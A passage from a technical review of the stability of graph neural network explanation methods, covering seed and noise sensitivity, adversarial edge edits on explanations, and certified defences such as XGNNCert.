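| Mutagenicity | 31 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| NCI1 | 32 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Proteins | 73 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
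| IMDB-B | 97 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.30 |

GNNExplainer's consistency between random seeds falls steadily as the graphs get larger. Its explanations look stable on AIDS, but each has ten edges, which is most of an average AIDS molecule, so any two would overlap. On IMDB-B, two runs on the same graph and the same GNN share only about three of their ten edges. RCExplainer doesn't follow this pattern, and its runs on Proteins share more than nine edges out of ten.

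GNNExplainer may be closer to chance than the table suggests. Any graph with ten or fewer edges automatically gets a similarity of 1, so the random column is too low for datasets with many small graphs. GNNExplainer and CF² also both scored 0.28 on Proteins and 0.80 on AIDS for all three new architectures. Scores that match across methods and architectures may mainly reflect the sizes of the graphs. Running a random explainer on the same graphs would show how close GNNExplainer is to chance.

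Kosan and colleagues conclude that stability across architectures is the hardest kind to achieve. For GNNExplainer, though, changing the architecture alters the explanations hardly more than changing the seed does, so most of the disagreement doesn't come from the GNN. The architecture clearly matters for RCExplainer, whose similarity on Proteins drops from 0.88 to 0.40. That drop is a fault in the explainer only if the GNNs base their predictions on the same parts of the protein.

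### Different edges, same prediction

An explanation can change a lot and still be sufficient. Kosan and colleagues measured sufficiency as the share of graphs for which the GNN predicts the original class from the ten-edge explanation alone. On Mutagenicity and AIDS, this share mostly fell as they added random edges. On Proteins and IMDB-B, it held steady for some explainers even though the explanations' edges changed. GNNExplainer's edges also varied between runs with different seeds, but its sufficiency hardly changed. Kosan and colleagues recommend GNNExplainer as one of the two best explainers for sufficiency.

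They infer that a graph often has several explanations of similar quality, so any single one is incomplete. Their necessity test supports this, since removing up to ten explanatory edges seldom changed the GNN's prediction on Proteins and IMDB-B. Either the rest of the graph still held enough evidence for the class, or the explainer had picked the wrong edges.

They also deleted the explanatory edges from every graph and trained a new GNN on what was left. Its accuracy came close to the original's, which shows that the datasets contain redundant evidence about the class. It doesn't show which evidence the original GNN used, because the new one may have learned to use evidence that the original didn't. So they go too far when they take the result as a sign that explainers hardly capture the real cause of the predictions.

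### Why the edges change

GNNExplainer fits each graph separately. If a randomly added edge happens to raise the probability of "mutagenic" on one molecule, GNNExplainer will keep it, because nothing in its loss identifies the edge as noise. PGExplainer can't fit that edge separately, since it uses the same scoring network for every graph. Kosan and colleagues attribute the difference under noise to this distinction. It explains the differences between seeds less well, because CF² also fits each graph separately, yet its runs agreed more than PGExplainer's on Mutagenicity (0.77 against 0.69) and much more on MUTAG (0.79 against 0.52).

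An explainer can mark different subgraphs in different runs when more than one is sufficient for the prediction. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* gives an example from film reviews, where the nodes are words and the edges are grammatical links. One review, labelled positive, says that *Sweet Home Alabama* won't win any Academy Awards but will win some hearts. GNNExplainer marked "definitely win some hearts" in one run and "win academy awards" in the next.

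Both phrases preserve the positive prediction. The first is plausibly what made the GNN classify the review as positive, while the second sounds positive only because the explainer cut off the negation. GNNExplainer's loss depends on the predicted class and the size of the subgraph, so it can't distinguish a real alternative from a fragment that the GNN misreads.

GNNExplainer starts with random edge weights and improves them step by step, and its loss can have many local minima. If a molecule has two nitro groups and either is sufficient for the prediction, the size penalty pushes GNNExplainer to keep only one, and which one it keeps depends on the random starting weights. If there were only one good solution, every run would find it given enough steps, whatever the seed. Fixing the seed makes the output repeatable, but the choice between the groups is still arbitrary.

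PGExplainer and many self-interpretable GNNs score an edge from the vectors of its end nodes, which contain information about the neighbourhood. A change two edges away can therefore alter an edge's score even if the edge's role in the prediction stays the same.

### Matching the embedding as well as the prediction

*Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations* addresses the problem of subgraphs that give the right prediction for the wrong reason. It proposes that the explainer look for a subgraph whose embedding, the GNN's internal representation, is also similar to that of the whole graph. Suppose the embedding has two coordinates and the final classifier uses only the first. If the whole molecule is at (4, 1), fragments at (4, 1.2) and (4, −6) both get the same prediction as the molecule, but comparing embeddings shows that the second fragment is represented very differently.

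The paper adds an *alignment loss* to the explainer's usual objective. In simplified form, the explainer minimises

$$H_C(\hat Y,\hat Y')+\lambda\sum_{l}\big\|s^{l}(G)-s^{l}(G')\big\|^2$$

subject to the usual limit on size. The term $H_C$ is the prediction loss, $G'$ is the candidate explanation, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the alignment. To get $s^l$, the method collects embeddings from many graphs at layer $l$ and clusters them into about 20 groups. The centres of the groups serve as *anchors*, and $s^l(G)$ lists the distances from the graph's embedding to each anchor. This gives more weight to the directions in which real graphs differ. A simpler variant compares the two embeddings directly.

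With alignment, the average structural Hamming distance between the top six edges across five runs on Tree-Grid fell from 4.39 to 2.21 for GNNExplainer. For PGExplainer it fell from 1.38 to 0.13, so its runs selected almost the same edges. The reductions were proportionally smaller on molecules, from 4.78 to 3.95 for GNNExplainer and from 3.42 to 1.86 for PGExplainer. This may be because molecules contain more subgraphs that produce similar embeddings, so different runs could still select different subgraphs even with alignment.

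The explanations also recovered more of the accepted motifs. PGExplainer's AUC against the nitro and amino groups rose from 83.7% to 94.5%. Such scores measure how well explanations match the known chemistry, not how accurately they describe the GNN.

A further experiment tests faithfulness more directly, using a dataset in which a motif (a cycle, house or grid) determines the class and the rest of the graph, the base, is a tree, ladder or wheel. In one version, each motif tends to appear with a particular base, so a GNN can partly rely on the base. A GNN trained on this version was 99.4% accurate on similar graphs but only 76.5% accurate once the link between motif and base was removed. PGExplainer gave nearly the same explanations for this GNN as for one trained without the link, with AUCs against the motif of 0.748 and 0.711. With alignment, the AUC was 0.795 for the unbiased GNN and 0.266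 for the biased one.

So plain PGExplainer missed a real change in what the GNN had learned, and alignment exposed it. But the aligned explainer may have overcorrected. Its AUC dropped to 0.266, which means that it usually ranked motif edges below base edges. A GNN that used only the base would get about a third of the unlinked graphs right, and this one got three quarters, so it must still have used the motifs a good deal.

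The theoretical argument for alignment is weaker than the experiments. The paper proposes to maximise the information shared by the graph $G$, the explanation $G'$ and the prediction $\hat Y$ together, and expands it as

$$I(G;G';\hat Y)=I(G';\hat Y)+I(G;G')+H(G'\mid G,\hat Y)-H(G')$$

It then drops the last two terms, arguing that they mostly reflect the size limit. This leaves the old objective, $I(G';\hat Y)$, plus a term that rewards similarity to the graph. But the prediction is a function of the graph, so $H(G'\mid G,\hat Y)$ equals $H(G'\mid G)$, and the last three terms in the expansion sum to zero. The full expansion therefore equals the old objective, and the alignment term remains only because the derivation drops the terms that would cancel it. Alignment may still be a good idea, but the evidence for it is experimental.

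The paper suggests in its closing remarks that more robust explanations would be more general and could also give better class-level interpretations, but none of its experiments test this.

### Redundant edges in self-interpretable GNNs

Two earlier papers by Tai, Zhong and colleagues found that self-interpretable GNNs also have these problems, even though they select the explanation before predicting. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* summarises and builds on both papers.

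*Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (2025) found that the explanations often contain edges irrelevant to the task, because the penalty on size is too weak. This is partly because the same penalty applies to all graphs, even though some need more edges than others. Researchers also tend to choose the penalty's strength by accuracy on held-out graphs, which a few useless edges in an explanation may not reduce.

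GAT, a GNN whose attention weights serve as the explanation, has no size penalty. On Mutagenicity, its average edge weight was 0.89, so the explanation included nearly the whole molecule. Feeding GAT only the weighted explanation changed the predicted class of 0.37% of molecules, but this low rate is weak evidence of faithfulness because so little was left out.

The 2025 paper's remedy, *Explanation Ensemble*, compares several independently trained GNNs and treats edges on which they differ as unreliable. With five GNNs, this takes about 400% more computation.

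*Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (2026) continues training a single GNN with an extra penalty on self-inconsistency, the difference between the edge masks from the first and second pass. For SMGNN, a self-interpretable GNN with an explicit size penalty, this raised the AUC against annotated explanations on BENZENE, a molecule dataset, from 84.4% to 90.1%.

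With GAT, the same training lowered the AUC on Mutagenicity from 91.7% to 81.8%. The average edge weight rose to 0.9999, so GAT marked nearly every edge as important. This made its explanations trivially self-consistent, and they preserved every prediction. Adding a size penalty raised the AUC to 98.3%. Training that rewards consistency therefore also needs a way to keep explanations small.

### Why only some edges change

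*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises* (May 2026) examines why the two masks differ when the GNN's parameters haven't changed. The direct cause is that an edge's score depends on its surroundings. On the second pass, edges with low weights carry weaker messages, which changes the node vectors and therefore the edge scores.

Although that would suggest all scores should change, the important edges mostly stay the same. The paper's *latent-signal hypothesis* divides the edges into three groups. Some have a positive signal that keeps their scores high whatever surrounds them, and some have a negative signal that keeps their scores low. The rest have no signal, so their scores depend on context. In the nitro molecule, the nitrogen–oxygen bonds might have a positive signal, since the two elements alone identify them. A ring bond with no signal might get a high score only because it is close to the nitro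 group.

The size penalty affects how many edges fall into each group because it limits the total weight the GNN can assign. When the limit is loose, some unimportant edges can keep high scores. Tightening it lowers those scores, but if the limit is too tight, even important edges lose their stable scores.

The paper tests this with SMGNN on BA-2Motifs. For each edge, it compares the change in the edge's score with the average change in the scores of neighbouring edges. Under a weak penalty, these changes were more strongly correlated for unimportant edges, and important edges stayed largely stable. At a penalty strength of 0.5, the correlation for important edges rose substantially, and accuracy fell from about 95–97% to 93%. At a strength of 1, important edges could depend on their surroundings more than unimportant edges did, and accuracy fell to 81%.

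These results fit the hypothesis, but BA-2Motifs is an awkward dataset for testing it. The paper suggests that the signals come from features of the end nodes that don't depend on the neighbourhood. In BA-2Motifs all nodes have identical features, so a house edge differs from other edges only in its surroundings. Perhaps important edges are stable there because their neighbours are mostly important edges that also keep their high weights on the second pass. The final scoring step may also contribute, because it squashes scores into the range from 0 to 1, and a score close to either end changes very little even when the network's raw output changes.

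The paper also derives a condition for staying within the budget with probability $q$. The condition counts each context-driven edge as using $\mu_c+\tfrac12\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$ of the budget, where $\mu_c$ is the average score of such edges. When $q$ is at least 0.8, the second term is at least 1, the highest score an edge can have. The condition then requires at least as much budget as if every context-driven edge had the maximum score, so it gives little quantitative support for the hypothesis. The paper calls the hypothesis a mechanistic perspective, not a causal proof, because the GNN's parameters don't directly show the three groups.

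### Using the instability to correct the scores

The same paper turns self-inconsistency into a correction called *Self-Denoising*. It runs the GNN a second time on its own explanation and lowers the score of every edge that changed:

$$\tilde m=\max\big(0,\,(1-\eta\,\Delta s)\,m\big)$$

Here $m$ is the edge's first score, $\Delta s$ is the absolute difference between its two scores, and $\eta$ is the strength of the correction. The method requires no retraining and adds 4–6% to the running time.

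Suppose an important edge has a score of 0.70 and an instability of 0.05, while an unimportant edge has a score of 0.80 and an instability of 0.40. The original explanation ranks them the wrong way round. They swap places once

$$\eta>\frac{0.80-0.70}{0.80\times0.40-0.70\times0.05}=\frac{0.10}{0.285}\approx0.35$$

| Strength $\eta$ | Important edge | Unimportant edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.800 |
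| 0.35 | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| 0.5 | 0.683 | 0.640 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.480 |

Changing the scores also changes the graph that the classifier receives, so a large $\eta$ can alter the prediction. For a two-class classifier that randomly keeps each edge according to its score, the paper proves that the expected probability shifts by at most $\eta\sum m\,\Delta s$. If the two edges above are the only unstable ones, the sum is 0.355, and the bound guarantees a shift of less than 0.1 only up to $\eta=0.28$, which is too weak to correct the ranking. The real shift may well be smaller than the bound, so the paper tries several values of $\eta$ and checks accuracy on held-out graphs after briefly retraining the classifier on the corrected explanations.

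Self-Denoising raised the AUC against annotated explanations in all 16 combinations of four self-interpretable GNNs and four datasets. The largest gain was 3.9 percentage points, for GAT on BENZENE. Gains were small where explanations already matched the annotations closely, as with GSAT on Mutagenicity (99.0% to 99.1%). Applying Self-Denoising before Explanation Ensemble generally worked better than the ensemble alone, so the two methods seem to correct partly different errors.

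Results on faithfulness were mixed. For GAT on Mutagenicity, the share of molecules whose predicted class changed when the GNN was given only the explanation rose from 0.37% to 1.22% after the correction. The corrected explanations were also smaller, with an average weight of 0.74 instead of 0.89, and the paper argues that faithfulness scores of this kind favour redundant explanations.

The formula can also penalise the wrong edges. Because it uses the absolute difference, an edge whose score rises from 0.5 to 0.9 on the second pass is penalised as much as one whose score falls from 0.5 to 0.1. An unimportant edge keeps its high score if that score is stable. The paper doesn't test whether corrected explanations change less when the graph is randomly altered, which is a separate question from whether they match the annotations.

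### Weighing stability against fidelity

An explainer that optimises directly for stability may have to give up some fidelity. The method in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta, 2026) lets users weight fidelity, stability and *interpretability* separately. Its fidelity score combines sufficiency and necessity, and interpretability means the presence of familiar motifs typical of the predicted class.

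The method first searches for the connected subgraph with the best mix of fidelity and interpretability. It repeats this search on ten perturbed versions of the graph, then searches the original graph again with a bonus for resembling the explanations found so far:

$$\text{stab}(G')=\sum_{i=0}^{10}R_i\cdot\text{sim}(G',E_i)$$

$E_0$ is the first explanation of the original graph, $E_1$ to $E_{10}$ are the explanations of the perturbed graphs, and $R_i$ is the combined fidelity and interpretability score of $E_i$. The function sim measures how similar two subgraphs are.

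On MUTAG, with at most ten edges per explanation, Verma and colleagues found that fidelity and stability rose together, while fidelity traded off against interpretability. The balance between the weights on fidelity and interpretability accounted for 68% to 95% of the variance in the results, depending on the measure. Adding the stability weight explained at most another 5.6 percentage points.

Their definition of stability probably contributes to this agreement. Each $E_i$ is weighted by $R_i$, so resembling a high-fidelity explanation raises the score more than resembling a low-fidelity one. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that their stability score is built from the other two measures. A plain measure of overlap between explanations might conflict with fidelity more often.

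BA-2Motifs comes closer to showing a trade-off. The stability weight mattered more there, and including it raised the explained variance in fidelity from 26% to 46% with one of the two similarity functions. Interpretability broadly fell as the stability weight increased. Fidelity probably fell too, because the planted motif determines the class on this dataset, so interpretability and fidelity go together. Verma and colleagues attribute this to many subgraphs getting similar scores in the first search, after which the stability bonus favours a hybrid of them. The hybrid can resemble all the earlier explanations fairly well without containing the whole motif.

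## How far can a few worst-case edge changes move an explanation, and what can be guaranteed?

Researchers study the worst case with attacks and certificates. An attack finds one harmful set of edits, so the worst case is at least that bad. A certificate proves an upper limit on how bad it can be.

### The attacker's problem

In *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, Li and colleagues write the worst case as an optimisation problem:

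$$\max_{\tilde E}\;|E_S\setminus\tilde E_S|\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_S\subseteq\tilde E,\quad |E\,\triangle\,\tilde E|\le\xi,\quad \Lambda(G,\tilde G)<\tau,\quad f(\tilde G)=y$$

Here $E$ and $\tilde E$ are the graph's edges before and after the attack, and $E_S$ and $\tilde E_S$ are the corresponding explanatory edges. The attacker tries to make the explainer drop as many of its original explanatory edges as possible. The four constraints are the conditions on the edits described earlier, where $\xi$ is the budget, $f$ is the GNN and $y$ is the correct class.

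The statistic $\Lambda$ compares two graphs' node degrees by fitting a power law to each graph's degrees separately and to both sets together, and it grows as the joint fit gets worse. The limit $\tau\approx0.000157$ is very strict, because two samples from the same distribution would exceed it 99% of the time. But the test uses only degrees, so an edit to a molecule can pass it and still join two atoms that would never bond.

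Li and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Their attacks find approximate solutions, so the true worst case may be worse than their figures. The table gives the share of edges in the original explanation that disappeared from it after two edits. OGBN-Products is a large network that links products customers bought together.

| Explainer | MUTAG, random edits | MUTAG, attack | OGBN-Products, random edits | OGBN-Products, attack |
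|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 35% | 65% | 21% | 42% |
| PGExplainer | 45% | 65% | 8% | 36% |
| GSAT | 26% | 70% | 12% | 32% |

The gap between random and chosen edits matters most for PGExplainer on OGBN-Products. The method would look fairly stable there in a noise test, but two well-chosen edits replace over a third of its explanation.

GNNExplainer's explanations vary between runs even when the graph is not edited. In Kosan and colleagues' benchmark, explanations from two runs on the same MUTAG molecule had a Jaccard similarity of 0.57, which means that about 27% of the edges differed if the explanations were the same size. Most of the 35% change under random edits could therefore come from the explainer's own randomness, although the two papers may have used explanations of different sizes. The 65% change under attack is well above 27%.

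Li and colleagues also tried two simple defences. The first was to look for suspicious changes in the graph's structure, but every attacked graph was more than 95% similar to the original by two standard measures. The second, hiding the explainer's loss function from the attacker, helped somewhat. On MUTAG, the attack then replaced 43% of GNNExplainer's edges, 49% of PGExplainer's and 48% of GSAT's. The PGExplainer figure is only four points higher than with random edits.

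The edits also *transfer*, meaning they disturb explainers they weren't designed for. On MUTAG, they replaced 34.5% to 53.5% of the edges chosen by four explainers that work in other ways (one ranks edges by gradients, for example, and another fits a simpler model to the GNN's behaviour). Random edits replaced 11% to 18%.

The explanations may change because all these explainers share a weakness, or because the edits change what the GNN relies on, in which case the explanations should change too. The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because they measure overlap with the old explanation, not whether the new explanation is faithful on the new graph.

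*Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* compares explanations with a planted motif instead. On one artificial dataset, PGExplainer's Jaccard similarity with the motif fell from 0.641 to 0.375 after an average of 5.6 chosen edits, but only to 0.638 after 15 random edits.

That contrast is less impressive than it looks. The two-layer GNN classifies each node using information from at most two steps away, so in a graph of about 300 nodes, most random edits are too far from the node to affect its result. The attack can also delete the motif's own edges, which may account for part of the drop.

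The predicted class changed for only 0.2% of the nodes, but the probability of that class moved by 0.14 on average, so the GNN's output did change. Whether the attack did worse than random edits also depends on the measure. The random edits changed the edge masks more than the attack did (cosine similarity of 0.945 against 0.975), even though they hardly affected how well PGExplainer recovered the motif.

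### Does a sturdier classifier give steadier explanations?

Many defences try to stop an attacker from changing a GNN's prediction. *Robustness questions the interpretability of graph neural networks* (Lukyanov, Sazonov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such defences also make a GNN's explanations more stable. It covered seven defences, six architectures and five datasets (three citation networks and two networks of Amazon products). The defences included removing suspicious edges before training and training the GNN on attacked examples. The explainer was mainly GNNExplainer.

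Lukyanov and colleagues measure stability as the Euclidean distance between the masks before and after small random changes, so lower is better. The changes affected at most 5% of the features and removed at most 5% of the nodes. For two-layer GNNs on the citation networks, the distance was 1.50 without a defence and between 0.16 and 0.30 with one. They conclude that most popular defences improve interpretability.

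However, the defended GNNs also had much emptier masks. The share of nonzero entries was 35% without a defence and between 0.7% and 2% with one. If the same proportion of nonzero weights changes by the same amounts, the distance shrinks with the square root of their number. Going from 34.7% to 1% would then divide it by

$$\sqrt{34.7/1.0}\approx5.9$$

For adversarial training, at a density of 1%, the measured distance fell from 1.504 to 0.257, also a factor of 5.9. Across all seven defences, density alone predicts a 4- to 7-fold reduction, and the measured reduction was 5- to 9-fold. So on the citation networks, most of the apparent gain in stability could come from having fewer weights to compare.

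The Amazon networks are better evidence for a real effect. The distance fell by a factor of 2.2 to 4.9 there, while the factor expected from density is only about 1.5 to 1.6. But for three-layer GNNs on those networks, the fidelity score fell from 0.93 to about 0.85, so the steadier explanations were less sufficient for the prediction.

The paper's results don't support its text, which singles out adversarial training as bad for stability. Adversarial training beat the undefended GNN in every comparison, and an autoencoder-based defence did worst of the seven each time.

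The benchmark used random noise, not worst-case edits. There is also reason to doubt that these defences would stop the explanation attacks, because the defences aim to keep the predicted class from changing, and the attacks use only edits that leave it unchanged.

### V-InfoR

Another approach is to change the explainer. In *V-InFoR* (2023), Wang, Yin and colleagues distinguish minor from severe corruption. Minor corruption leaves the prediction unchanged, and a good explainer should ignore it. Severe corruption changes the prediction, so the explanation should include the altered edges as part of the reason for the new class.

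The explainer V-InfoR has two parts. The first is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress graphs and reconstruct them. For every node it outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and V-InfoR draws the node's vector at random from the distribution they define. Because the autoencoder learns from many graphs, the hope is that its vectors contain what the graphs share and leave out the quirks of a single corrupted one.

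The second part scores each edge from the sampled vectors of its two end nodes, much as PGExplainer does. It minimises

$$-\log P(\hat y\mid G_S)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(G_S\mid G)\,\|\,q(G_S)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the usual prediction loss for the explanation $G_S$. The right-hand term penalizes moving the edge probabilities away from a fixed prior $q$, in which every edge has the same chance of being kept. Like GSAT's penalty, it doesn't fix the explanation's size or require the explanation to be connected, which is useful because corrupted edges can be scattered across the graph.

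Wang and colleagues score explanations by the harmonic mean of the share of graphs for which the explanation is sufficient and the share for which it is necessary. With 20% of the edges flipped at random, V-InfoR scored 0.285 on molecules from Mutag, compared with 0.221 for the best of six existing explainers. Nearly all of the gain came from necessity, which rose from 12.6% to 17.0% of the molecules, so removing V-InfoR's explanation still left the prediction unchanged for 83% of them.

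These tests measure whether the explanation suits the corrupted graph, not whether it matches the clean graph's explanation. The attack in the experiments is also designed to change the prediction, which is a different problem from the one above. V-InfoR is an *empirical* defence, meaning it does well in experiments but comes with no proof, so a new attack could still defeat it.

### XGNNCert, step by step

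Li, Pang and colleagues, who had earlier devised the fragility attack, introduced a defence with a proof, XGNNCert, in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025). *ATEX-CF* (2026) describes it as the first certified guarantee for explanations in graph-level tasks. For an explanation with $k$ edges, XGNNCert guarantees that after any $M$ edge changes, the predicted class is the same and at least $\lambda$ of the $k$ edges are still in the explanation. The largest $M$ it can prove for a given $\lambda$ is the *certified perturbation size*.

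The method splits the graph so that each edit can affect only one piece, then takes a vote across the pieces. An example is a graph with 14 nodes and 16 edges, about average for the paper's SG+House dataset, where the motif is a house.

**Hashing.** XGNNCert assigns every pair of nodes to one of $T$ groups, whether or not an edge joins them. For nodes 12 and 21, it writes the numbers as the string "00120021", applies a standard hash function such as MD5, and takes the remainder after dividing the result by $T$. The group depends only on the node numbers, so an attacker can't move a pair to another group by editing the graph. With the default of $T=70$, the 91 pairs of nodes in our graph average 1.3 per group, and most of these pairs aren't joined by an edge.

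**Hybrid subgraphs.** Making one subgraph from the real edges in each group leaves most subgraphs empty, because 16 edges are spread over 70 groups. An explainer can do nothing with an empty subgraph, and in the experiments this version recovered only 4% to 10% of the true edges.

XGNNCert therefore adds padding. For group $i$ it picks about 30% of the other groups and inserts an edge for every pair of nodes in them, including pairs that the real graph doesn't connect:

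$$\mathcal E_H^{\,i}=\mathcal E^{\,i}\;\cup\bigcup_{j\in J_i}\mathcal E_C^{\,j}$$

Here $\mathcal E^{\,i}$ contains the real edges in group $i$, $J_i$ is the chosen set of other groups, and $\mathcal E_C^{\,j}$ contains all the pairs in group $j$. An attack does not change the padding. If an attacker adds or deletes an edge in group 5, only hybrid subgraph 5 changes, because any other hybrid that uses group 5 as padding contains that pair either way. So $M$ edits can change at most $M$ of the 70 hybrids.

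The GNN classifies each hybrid, and the most common class is the prediction. An ordinary explainer, such as PGExplainer, then explains every hybrid in that class. A pair of nodes gets one vote from each of these hybrids where its score is in the top 30%. The final explanation is the $k$ real edges with the most votes.

**The theorem.** Let $n_y$ and $n_b$ be the votes for the winning class $y$ and the runner-up $b$. One corrupted hybrid can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, so each edit reduces the lead by at most two. The same holds for votes on edges. The certified size is

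$$M^*=\min\left(\left\lfloor\frac{n_y-n_b+\mathbb 1(y<b)-1}{2}\right\rfloor,\;M_h\right)$$

where $M_h$ is the largest $M$ that satisfies

$$n_l-n_{h}+\mathbb 1(l<h)>2M$$

Each term $\mathbb 1(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. These terms break ties in favor of the lower-numbered class or edge.

Edge $l$ is the explanatory edge with the $\lambda$-th most votes, and $h$ is the competitor with the $(k-\lambda+1)$-th most votes. Suppose $k=6$ and we want at least two explanatory edges to survive, so $\lambda=2$. For fewer than two to survive, at least five competitors must enter the top six. This can't happen if the second-strongest explanatory edge stays ahead of the fifth-strongest competitor. The competitors include the $M$ absent pairs with the most votes, because the attacker might add them as edges.

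### Working out a certificate

Suppose the vote on the class is 50 to 20. An attacker can tie it at 35 to 35 with 15 edits, and the prediction survives the tie if the correct class is the lower-numbered one. Otherwise it survives up to 14 edits.

Now suppose edge $l$ has 40 votes and its competitor has 27.

| Edits | Explanatory edge, at worst | Competitor, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 27 |
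| 6 | 34 | 33 |
| 7 | 33 | 34 |

The explanation tolerates six edits. Both conditions have to hold, so the certificate is for the smaller number, six.

These edge votes are higher than the default settings would produce, though only the lead of 13 affects the result. With 30% padding, a pair of nodes appears in only about 22 of the 70 hybrids, so it can get at most that many votes. Even an edge that got all of those votes, against a competitor with none, would tolerate only 10 or 11 edits, so in practice the edge votes will often set the limit on edits.

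### What XGNNCert guarantees in experiments

Li and colleagues report that on SG+House, at least two of the five true edges remain in the explanation under an average of 6.2 arbitrary edge changes per test graph. The house actually has six edges, as the paper's own dataset statistics show.

Six changed edges is a lot in a graph of 16, but the certificate guarantees keeping only two of the six explanation edges. An explainer that picked six of the 16 edges at random would include $6\times6/16\approx2.3$ true ones on average. The certificate covers the worst case rather than the average, but an explanation that kept only two of its six edges would be of little use to a chemist.

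The changes are also not completely "arbitrary", because Li and colleagues assume that the attacker never deletes an explanatory edge. If the attacker could delete those edges, six edits could remove the entire house.

They then ran their earlier attack with two edits against XGNNCert and V-InfoR. The table gives the share of explanatory edges that changed. For comparison, I calculated the last column for a deliberately useless explainer, which ranks all pairs of nodes in a fixed order and returns the first $k$ that have an edge.

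| Dataset | V-InfoR | XGNNCert | Fixed list, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| SG+House | 48% | 7.4% | 33% |
| SG+Diamond | 73% | 0.0% | 40% |
| SG+Wheel | 65% | 4.2% | 25% |
| Benzene | 84% | 1.4% | 33% |
| FC | 63% | 1.4% | 40% |

XGNNCert is far more stable than V-InfoR, but the fixed list is too, since two added edges can push at most two others out of the explanation. V-InfoR samples its node vectors, and this randomness may also contribute to its instability. In the same paper, randomness alone made five runs of GNNExplainer on unedited graphs disagree on 37% of the edges for SG+House and 77% for FC.

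Li and colleagues leave GNNExplainer out of their main experiments because it gives a new answer on every run. This breaks the proof's assumption that an unchanged hybrid gets the same votes both times.

Stability has a cost in accuracy, especially on molecules. Benzene contains molecules with or without a benzene ring, and in FC the relevant parts are a fluorine atom and a carbon–oxygen double bond. These are the results from the paper's main accuracy tables, with PGExplainer, a standard graph convolutional network and 70 groups:

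| Dataset | True edges recovered, original | True edges recovered, XGNNCert | Correct predictions, original | Correct predictions, XGNNCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SG+House | 0.740 | 0.725 | 0.920 | 0.905 |
| Benzene | 0.552 | 0.468 | 0.758 | 0.723 |
| FC | 0.531 | 0.373 | 0.711 | 0.692 |

The table comparing XGNNCert with V-InfoR gives slightly higher recovery for SG+House (0.740) and FC (0.403). The loss on FC is large in both versions, so the paper's claim that XGNNCert maintains explanation accuracy seems too strong. Using 50 groups instead of 70 raises recovery to 0.497 on Benzene and 0.452 on FC. But fewer groups generally mean smaller certificates, because there are fewer votes to build up a lead. Explaining 70 hybrids also takes about 70 times the computation of explaining one graph, although the work can run in parallel.

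### What the certificate leaves out

The certified explanation describes the voting ensemble, not the original GNN. The GNN inside the ensemble also differs from the original, because Li and colleagues train it on hybrid subgraphs as well as normal graphs. When trained only on normal graphs, it misclassified 35% to 65% of the hybrids when there were 30 groups. A chemist who already uses a GNN would have to replace it with the ensemble to get the guarantee.

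The construction also limits how much of the graph's structure the ensemble can use. A hybrid depends on the input only through the nodes and the real edges in its own group. Our 16 edges can occupy at most 16 of the 70 groups, so at least 54 hybrids contain no real edges, only padding. Their votes would be the same if the graph had no edges.

If those 54 hybrids all vote for the same class, that class is safe against at least 18 edits, more than the graph has edges. The real edges also have little influence on the ranking of node pairs, so XGNNCert partly resembles the fixed list. It is somewhat more informative than that list because the votes still depend on the GNN and the node features, which presumably explain much of the 90.5% accuracy on SG+House. But a guarantee is easier to obtain when most of the hybrids contain only padding.

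XGNNCert also depends on how the nodes are numbered. An ordinary GNN gives the same output whatever order a molecule's atoms are listed in, but renumbering them changes XGNNCert's hash groups and therefore its votes. Across five random orderings, the share of true edges recovered had a standard deviation of 0.007 on Benzene and 0.037 on FC. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of relative stability, but an average over many molecules can stay constant while individual explanations change. The certificate covers only changes to edges, not renumbering.

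Node order can matter even for explainers that don't use a hash. *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) studies molecules with interchangeable parts, such as two identical groups in mirror-image positions. An explainer that treats nodes symmetrically must give both groups the same scores. If the top $k$ has room for only one of them, the tie has to be broken arbitrarily. On MUTAG, such explainers marked one group and left out the other in 4.8% to 36.7% of cases.

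The theorem certifies that the explanation stays the same, not that it was right to begin with. The fixed list, which needs no GNN, has a certificate too. After $M$ edits that spare the explanatory edges, at least $k-M$ of them remain.

### Explanations that remain valid

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks*, include faithfulness in the guarantee by asking whether the original subgraph would still explain the prediction after an edit, rather than whether an explainer would return the same subgraph. They also work with predictions for single nodes, which XGNNCert doesn't cover.

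Suppose a GNN $f$ gives node $v$ the label $l$ in graph $G$. A subgraph $G_w$ is a *$k$-robust counterfactual witness* if it meets three conditions:

- It is factual, meaning that the GNN still predicts $l$ from the subgraph alone: $f(v,G_w)=l$.
- It is counterfactual, meaning that the label changes without it: $f(v,G\setminus G_w)\neq l$.
- Both remain true, and the GNN still predicts $l$ on the whole graph, after anyone flips up to $k$ pairs of nodes outside $G_w$. Flipping a pair adds an edge if there was none and deletes it if there was one.

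In one of the paper's examples, a molecule is mutagenic because of a nitro group, and removing that group changes the label. But deleting two bonds elsewhere in the molecule leaves an aldehyde, another structure associated with mutations, and removing the nitro group then no longer changes the label. A robust witness must also include the relevant part of the aldehyde, even though the nitro group was enough to explain the original prediction.

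The first two conditions each take one run of the GNN to check, but the third is NP-hard to check in general. A graph with 100 nodes has 4,950 pairs, and there are about 20 billion ways to flip three of them. Finding a witness is co-NP-hard according to the paper. It may be even harder, because the proof sketch covers one candidate subgraph and one harmful set of flips, while showing that no witness exists requires finding harmful flips for every candidate.

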